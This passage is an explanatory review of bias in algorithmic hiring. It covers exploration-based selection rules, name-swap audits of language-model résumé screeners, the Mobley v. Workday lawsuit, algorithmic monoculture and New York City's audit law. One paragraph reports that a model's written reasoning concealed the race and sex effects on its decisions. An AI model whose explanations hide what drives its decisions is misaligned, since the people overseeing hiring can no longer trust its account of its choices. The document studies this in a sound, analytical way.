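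The real bonus depends on many characteristics, including education, work history, race and sex. The researchers did not program the rule to favor any group, but Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them.

### What each rule selected

The main results in the 2025 article cover only the updated and bonus rules. The earlier working paper, *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020), also covers the fixed rule. The two versions used somewhat different models, so the table lists their results separately.

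| Who or what chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share, 2020 version | Hiring yield, 2020 version | Black or Hispanic share, 2025 version | Hiring yield, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Fixed rule | about 2% | 15% | – | – |
| Updated rule | about 5% | 30% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Bonus rule | 23% | 25% | 24.3% | 27% |

Compared with the recruiters, the updated rule roughly tripled the hiring yield but halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the bonus rule more than doubled both. In the 2025 version, women made up 41% of those selected by the updated rule and 38% of those selected by the bonus rule, against 34% for the recruiters.

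Li and colleagues conclude that the company could have interviewed applicants who were both better and more diverse. That is true compared with its recruiters' choices, but an employer choosing between the two rules might still give up some yield for diversity. The long-term benefit of exploring is better knowledge of unfamiliar applicants, but the researchers saw no sign that either rule learned much during the 16 months they studied. They therefore simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. The bonus rule detected the rise sooner, because the updated rule selected few Black applicants and so had little chance to detect it. When they instead simulated a fall in minority applicants' quality, the bonus rule selected far fewer of them once it had detected the change.

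An employer that used the full bonus rule would treat applicants differently by race and sex, since both are inputs. Without race, ethnicity and sex, the rule still selected a group that was 14% Black or Hispanic, and its yield fell only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The full rule gives Asian applicants smaller bonuses because most people in the data are Asian. Without race as an input, their less common schools and jobs affect their bonuses more.

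The researchers also tried a quota that made a supervised model select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. With it, the hiring yield was only about 10%. But they applied the quota to every 100 applicants, which forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic person each time, however strong the candidates were. A quota over a longer period might have worked better.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

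The hiring yields for the rules are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the rules selected. Li and colleagues checked these estimates in three ways.

The simplest check used only people the company had interviewed. The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters, then compared the half of interviewees it scored highest with the half the updated rule scored highest. The company hired 7.5% of those who were only in the imitation model's top half and 16.7% of those who were only in the updated rule's top half. The bonus rule did about as well as the updated rule. However, recruiters might still be good at rejecting hopeless applicants, whom this check leaves out because they never reach an interview.

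The 2025 version estimates yields by inverse propensity weighting, which weights interviewees to reproduce the group each rule would have chosen. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain profile, each of those interviewees counts as 20 applicants. The 2020 version used a cruder method, giving each person the average result for interviewees of the same race, sex and education.

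Both methods assume that recruiters did not use information missing from the data to pick the best applicants within each profile. This is plausible here, because recruiters worked from standardized online applications and never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot promise that the data missed, the few applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than the many chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

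Random assignment also allowed a third check. Some applicants got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Among these applicants, the researchers compared those with high and low scores under each rule.

| | Hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, updated rule | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| High score, updated rule | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low score, bonus rule | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| High score, bonus rule | 8.5% | 9.8% |

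The differences in hiring rates are in the same direction as the results of the other checks, but they are small relative to their standard errors and could be due to chance. The bonus rule's effect on diversity could also be due to chance. The clearest result is that following the updated rule in borderline cases would reduce the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees.

The checks all measure quality by whether an applicant was hired, although managers' hiring decisions may also be biased. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among these, those the imitation model scored highest were less likely to get a top rating, so there is no sign that recruiters accepted a lower hiring yield to find better workers.

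### Language models and the paired test

A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text and writes answers to instructions, called prompts. An employer can give it a résumé and a job description and ask for a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no decision. This doesn't require hiring records, but it also provides no evidence that the model's answers predict performance in that employer's jobs.

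In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognize the better of two résumés. They created pairs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and up to three more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in at most half of the pairs, mostly because it declined to choose.

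Researchers usually test for bias by giving the model the same résumé with different names, and sometimes with other signs of race or sex. They took this paired test from experiments on human employers. In one such experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

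Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, for decisions on 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a White name and one with a Black name. In 953 pairs it approved only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. Pairs in which both candidates received the same decision don't affect the gap in approval rates, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favor of White names. If the model were equally likely to favor either name, a gap this large would be extremely unlikely.

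Early tests often found bias against women or minorities, but the results were not uniform. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favored female names in only 11.1% of cases. In another study that Keita and colleagues cite, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

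Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that details about an employer can bias language models that screen candidates. With simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Adding details to these prompts that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, produced gaps of up to about 12%, all favoring Black over White candidates or women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9% when the prompt included a description of Meta.

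The models were still biased when résumés had no names and the researchers added only an alumni group. They favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its explanations never mentioned race or sex.

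Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *v*. By comparing the average lists for texts about different groups, the researchers found a direction *u* associated with race and another associated with sex. They then moved every *v* to a neutral midpoint *b* along each direction:

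*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

The method kept the gaps below 2.5% in four models, although one model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 percentage points. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models usually do not give their customers.

### Why the results point in different directions

Results depend partly on which model is tested. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same task of deciding, yes or no, whether to call back candidates for entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5 favored White names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onward significantly favored White names. Nine of them favored Black names, by up to 3 points, and most of those tested for sex differences favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

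Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias overcorrected at first and later improved. They did not test this explanation, and the evidence for a reversal between generations is weak because only one of their models dates from before 2024. Castleman and colleagues also found that most models selected White men least often among equally qualified candidates, while GPT-5 chose almost evenly.

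The prompt can affect bias as much as the model does. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the gaps with Meta's description disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases do not explain the bias. The wording of the job advertisement can also have an effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models playing job seekers rated their interest in advertisements. With exclusionary wording, the ratings were lowest when the job seeker was Black.

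Results also depend on the model's task. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had 12 versions, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1% to 2.8%. A model might therefore approve women slightly more often but suggest paying them less.

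But the researchers in that experiment changed descriptions as well as names and pronouns, using words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they used the same descriptions for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

Names are imperfect signals of race. They can also suggest education, income or citizenship, so a model may react to one of these rather than to race. Many Black people do not have distinctively Black names, so a test that uses only such names may not show how a model treats their résumés.

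### Age, disability and newer models

These experiments reveal little about age. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same age, and Karvonen and Marks did not test age or disability. The gap is serious because the lawsuit against the software company Workday includes claims by older applicants. Age is also harder to isolate than a name, because a résumé reveals it through graduation dates and years of experience, and experience is a real qualification.

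Glazko and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Keita and colleagues, found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards. Instructions about fairness reduced the bias. In experiments on human employers, discrimination against older and disabled applicants has been at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

The newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026, and Keita and colleagues' November 2026 study used older ones, so neither shows how models released after April 2026 behave. Results have varied so much between models that an employer should not assume a new model behaves like its predecessor.

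### How people use the recommendations

Many employers leave the final choice to a person, who could correct a biased recommendation, but an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) suggests that people often do not. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the experiment's 528 participants followed biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time. Recruiters who have to work with the people they select might be more careful, but the doctors who used the care-management score also did little to correct its bias.

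Encouraging people to overrule the software is not a reliable remedy. Li and colleagues cite a study in which companies got worse hiring results when managers made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions. Human reviewers help only if they have relevant information that the software lacks or know which of its errors to look for.

### What changing a name can and cannot show

A paired test can provide good evidence that a name affects a model's decision, because everything else on the résumé stays the same. It does not show which candidate received the right score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included résumés without names. Some models gave named candidates lower scores than nameless ones, and others gave them higher scores. A model can raise or lower scores equally for every group, and a comparison between two names would not detect this.

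The larger limitation of name-swapping tests is that they can miss disparate impact. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed such a test, because changing an applicant's name does not change whether they have a diploma, yet it excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than White applicants. A language model can have the same effect if it gives too much weight to prestigious colleges or unbroken careers. Even a model that slightly favors Black names may select a smaller share of real Black applicants than of White ones.

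Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure these effects separately. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population data so that education, experience, names and addresses vary between groups roughly as they do in reality. They then divided the total effect of sex or race on a model's score into three parts:

total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through name and address + direct effect.

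They estimate the effect through qualifications, for example, by asking how the average score would change if women had the education and experience they would have had as men but kept the same names and addresses. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, the direct effect and the combined effect of the other two parts were both significant but nearly canceled each other out, so a comparison of average scores would have missed them.

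Yu and colleagues also found direct effects in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the candidate's sex or race and had no photo. They conclude that the models inferred the missing attribute. But a model can infer it only from the résumé's contents, and the analysis sorted details such as names into broad categories. Some of the "direct" effect may therefore come from information in the names that those categories left out.

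The division also depends on which inputs count as legitimate. Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as qualifications, but under *Griggs*, an employer must show that requiring them is related to the job. Their résumés are synthetic, so the results do not give the selection rates for any real employer. To find its own rates, an employer has to run the tool on its applicants and compare the groups.

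## The Workday lawsuit and New York City's audit law

Applicants who claim in a US court that a hiring tool has a disparate impact start by comparing groups' selection rates, and must then connect any difference to the tool. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which a rejected applicant brought in 2023 against Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. The court has so far ruled on whom the applicants may sue and who may join the suit, but not on whether the software discriminates. Also in 2023, New York City began to require independent audits of such tools and publication of the results.

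### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Since 1991, Title VII has set out how such a case proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

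Suppose software ranks 600 white and 400 Black applicants, and recruiters work down the list until they have interviewed 100 people. They interview 75 white applicants (12.5%) and 25 Black applicants (6.25%), an impact ratio of 0.5. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the plaintiffs must also show that the ranking caused the gap. If the recruiters mostly ignored the ranking, or first removed everyone without a degree, something else may have caused it. Where the parts of a hiring process cannot be separated for analysis, Title VII allows plaintiffs to challenge the process as a whole.

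Plaintiffs can also challenge the software's ranking alone, and can win even if the employer's overall hiring passes the four-fifths rule. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that shuts out Black candidates at an earlier stage.

At the second step, the employer needs evidence that people ranked higher do that job better. A vendor's claim that its software is accurate in general would probably not be enough. At the third step, the plaintiffs might propose structured interviews, whose scores differ less by race, or a different version of the same model.

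Age claims follow different rules under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court said in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that this defense does not depend on whether a less harmful alternative exists. The third step therefore matters for the race and sex claims against Workday but not for the federal age claim, which has advanced furthest.

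### Mobley's claims and the 2024 ruling

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and been rejected every time. One company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. Mobley infers that software made these decisions.

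The complaint alleges that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing staff and repeat their biases, and that personality tests screen out people with depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

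Workday replied that it is a software vendor and that the discrimination laws cover only employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defense in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs that function.

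Lin illustrated the problem with a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

Lin also ruled that Workday is not an employment agency, because the complaint did not show that it finds workers for employers. Under the ruling, a vendor is not liable as an agent if its software only applies criteria the employer has chosen, as a spreadsheet might. Proskauer reports that Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

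At this stage, a court assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The ruling therefore means that a vendor can be liable for disparate impact, not that Workday is. It also does not bind other courts.

### The age collective

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". People take part in a collective action only if they opt in, unlike in most class actions.

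Under Lin's definition, an applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire, and Workday then passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the parties to work out which labels count as a recommendation.

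Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin replied that the central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, has one answer for the whole group. Applicants who want only a court order to stop the practice do not have to show that they would have been hired, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still matter for damages.

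Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin answered that an accusation of widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The opt-in deadline was March 7, 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and just over 15,000 people joined.

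The certification is a weak sign of how the case will end. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a low bar. Lin also postponed most of the dispute over evidence to a second stage, when Workday could ask to break up the collective.

The age claim could also fail on legal grounds, even if the software does disadvantage older applicants. Workday argued in January 2026 that the ADEA does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that the full appeals courts of the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, reports that Lin rejected the argument on March 6. In July, Lin also refused to let Workday appeal immediately, because an appeal would not end the case sooner (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age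 Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, could still side with Workday on a later appeal, which would defeat the federal age claim.

### California law, disability and access to evidence

The plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Several of them live in other states, so Workday argued that California law did not protect them. On June 22, 2026, Lin let the state claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday can be liable for its own part in hiring, even if its customers are not. If the ruling stands, applicants anywhere in the country may be able to sue California-based vendors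 under the state's law.

The same ruling revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and is a cancer survivor. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint didn't explain how software could detect either condition from a job application. The new version alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from medical leave or from work patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. This would be proxy discrimination, but nobody has yet shown that Workday's tools do it. Lin also struck a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about Workday's own hiring, without ruling on the merits of either, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

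A ruling on evidence may matter more to the outcome. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data and results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

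Beeler also declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no right to demand it from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did get access to reports that Workday had filed with the government about its own workforce.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay private. This protects companies that find problems, and without that protection some might not look for them. But outsiders then cannot check a vendor's claim that its tests came out well.

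### Workday's case against the group claims

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for permission to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Its filings describe three features: Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's main arguments:

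- Two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.
- For the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
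- The plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

Some of this has support outside the case. The city and county governments in Baltimore told a reporter that they use Workday but not its AI screening (Marbella 2026, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*). When an employer doesn't use the AI screening, the algorithm can't be the reason it rejects an applicant.

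If people over 40 do equally badly at employers that have the features switched off, something other than the features is probably holding them back. But Workday's comparison relied on what individual plaintiffs reported, and most applications fail at any employer. It would be more useful to compare the gap in selection rates between older and younger applicants at employers with the features and at employers without them, but nobody has published those figures.

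A long run of rejections is also weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If every application independently had that chance, about one in 2,600 people would get no offers from 100 applications. With a 3% chance each time, about one in 20 would get none. With so many applications, thousands of people would probably have records like Mobley's even if no tool discriminated.

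Without the missing age data, the plaintiffs cannot complete the first step of the age claim. But the court has not let them obtain applicant data through Workday, and Lin observed in 2025 that graduation years can often stand in for age. Workday told HR Dive, about the suit in general, that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions. The first point would answer a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, since Duke Power's diploma rule was also based only on a qualification.

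Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be an obstacle to a class action, because a court must find that they can adequately represent absent class members. In January 2026 Lin said evidence indicated the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

### One vendor, many employers

More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. When employers judge applicants separately, someone underrated by one has another chance with the next, but if they all rely on the same score, they all make the same mistake about that person.

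The test in the 1989 National Academies study failed 50% of the good Black carpenters and 15% of the good white ones. Suppose five employers each used a different test with those error rates, and the tests' mistakes were unrelated. About 3% of the good Black carpenters and 0.008% of the good white ones would fail all five. If the employers shared one test, those figures would be 50% and 15%. Each employer's impact ratio would be the same in both cases, so auditing employers one at a time could not reveal the difference.

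Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that employers can also lose from it. When two firms hire from the same pool and judge candidates independently, the second can hire a good candidate whom the first missed. A shared algorithm removes that second, independent judgment. Each firm may gain by adopting the algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own judgment, yet the firms together may make worse hires.

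Models from different vendors can also make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person?* that models trained on shared data tended to fail the same individuals. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognizing speech, images and text. For some people, every system on the market gave wrong results, and when one system improved, it mostly helped people whom its competitors already handled correctly. The study shows that deployed systems can repeatedly fail the same person, but it did not examine hiring tools, so it doesn't show how often this happens to job seekers.

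How far it applies to Workday depends on facts still in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with one job posting, so the same person can be a "low" match for one job and a "strong" match for another. That makes total exclusion less likely than in the carpenter example. But if the tool fails to recognize a skill because of how older applicants describe it, the error could recur in every posting that lists that skill.

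### Equally accurate models that select different people

A developer can usually choose among many models that predict about equally well. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes how such models can differ in how they treat individuals and groups.

Suppose a developer tests two models on 200 past employees, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Eighty of the 200 turned out to be good workers. Each model picks the 40 people it would have invited to interview. One model relies mainly on unbroken employment and the other on a work sample. In this invented example, both inputs predict performance equally well, but more people in group B have career gaps.

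| | Model 1 (employment history) | Model 2 (work sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 28 | 22 |
| Selected from group B | 12 | 18 |
| Good workers among the 40 selected | 30 | 30 |
| Correct predictions, out of 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Impact ratio | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Each model correctly selects 30 people and rejects 110 of those who did badly, so each is right about 70% of the time. If 25 people are selected by both models, then another 30 are selected by only one, and their result depends entirely on which model the developer chose.

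Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. They can disagree about a person only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is 60% of people if each model has an error rate of 30%, and 10% if each has an error rate of 5%. Hiring models are far from perfect, so they can disagree about many people.

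In a lawsuit, model 2 would be a natural candidate for the third step. The employer could not easily argue that it needs model 1, because model 2 finds as many good workers. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a legal duty to search for such models before they use a model, because they have the data and can search much more cheaply than a plaintiff.

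The arbitrariness is also harder to defend when many employers use the same model. If only one employer chooses model 1, an applicant with a career gap can apply to another. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by a single company does not necessarily wrong anyone, but arbitrary exclusion from much of the job market does.

### The limits of searching for an alternative

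Multiplicity makes it plausible that a less discriminatory model exists, but doesn't guarantee it. Changing the label was enough to alter the racial make-up of the care-management group, but the FTC found no credit score that had much smaller differences between groups and still predicted claims well. If nearly all the useful inputs differ between groups in the same direction, models that weight them differently will have similar results.

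Chance can also mislead a search. With 100 people in each group, the gap between the groups' selection rates under model 2 has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. A developer who tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best impact ratio will have chosen it partly because of luck, and the ratio may fall with real applicants. For this reason, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a definition based on numbers alone will not work and that courts need some standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational limits on the search, but consider them weak enough for companies to search in practice.

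Equal accuracy is also only as meaningful as the label. Two models that look equally accurate on the records of past employees might differ considerably on applicants the employer never hired.

Choosing a model for its racial results also carries legal risk, because a court might see it as a way around the ban on adjusting test scores by race. The employer could reasonably reply that choosing model 2 before anyone applies changes nobody's score, and that it then scores every applicant with the same formula. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to all races. Replacing a model already in use, after seeing whom it rejected, is riskier because it resembles what New Haven did.

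A more practical difficulty is that plaintiffs need the inputs, the outcomes and applicants' race or sex to build a rival model. Beeler's order shows how hard it can be to get these from a vendor.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require independent audits of algorithms for bias. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend candidates for hiring or promotion, if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least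 ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Many tools give a score without selecting anyone. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group whose scores are above the median for everyone in the sample:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group.

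The median may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and both groups' scores follow bell curves, with group A's average a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 550 people in group A and 450 in group B score above the overall median, so the published impact ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths. If the employer interviews the 100 people with the highest scores, about 63 will be from group A and 37 from group B, which is an impact ratio of 0.59.

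The audit also does not cover age or disability, two of the main subjects of the Workday case. It does not test whether scores predict performance, so it provides no evidence for the second step of a disparate-impact case. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and a pooled ratio can hide a low one at a single employer. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although applicants could then cite the figure in a lawsuit.

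### Compliance in New York

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because many may not use a tool that it covers. Under the city's rules, a score counts as substantially assisting a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its hiring meets this definition, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

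An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, since publishing the ratio could invite a lawsuit. The published audits are therefore probably not representative of the tools in use.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Auditors rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found 17 possible violations, compared with the department's one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

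That is a weakness in the law's design as much as in its enforcement. The department relied heavily on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

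### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September the EEOC instructed its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines extended the federal retreat from disparate impact. This is a marked change from 2024, when the EEOC supported Mobley's argument that a vendor could be liable.

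None of this repeals Title VII. An applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court after the agency closes it. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in May 2025 that federal agencies would bring few or no new cases and that private and state claims would increase. The Workday case has continued without federal help, though private plaintiffs lack the EEOC's power to demand records before a lawsuit. Courts do not have to follow the Justice Department's opinion, but defendants can ask them to adopt its reasoning.

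Some plaintiffs bring claims that don't rely on disparate impact and so need no statistics about groups. In January 2026, applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They claim that its profiles of job seekers are a kind of credit report, which would give applicants the right to see and correct them.

### State rules

California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems in employment. They require employers to keep the related records for four years and make an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence. Starting in January 2027, separate privacy rules will require employers to notify applicants about some automated decisions. These rules and Lin's June ruling make California law the most promising alternative for the Workday plaintiffs if their federal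 age claim fails.

HB 3773, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell applicants and workers when they use it. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

Colorado's position is less settled. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, so the original duties never took effect. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes reasonable care as the standard but does not clearly distinguish the old act from its replacement, so it is weak evidence that the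 duty survived.

Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using their reliance on an automated tool as a defense to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but does not have to. From October 2027, employers will have to disclose more about their tools, including what data they use.
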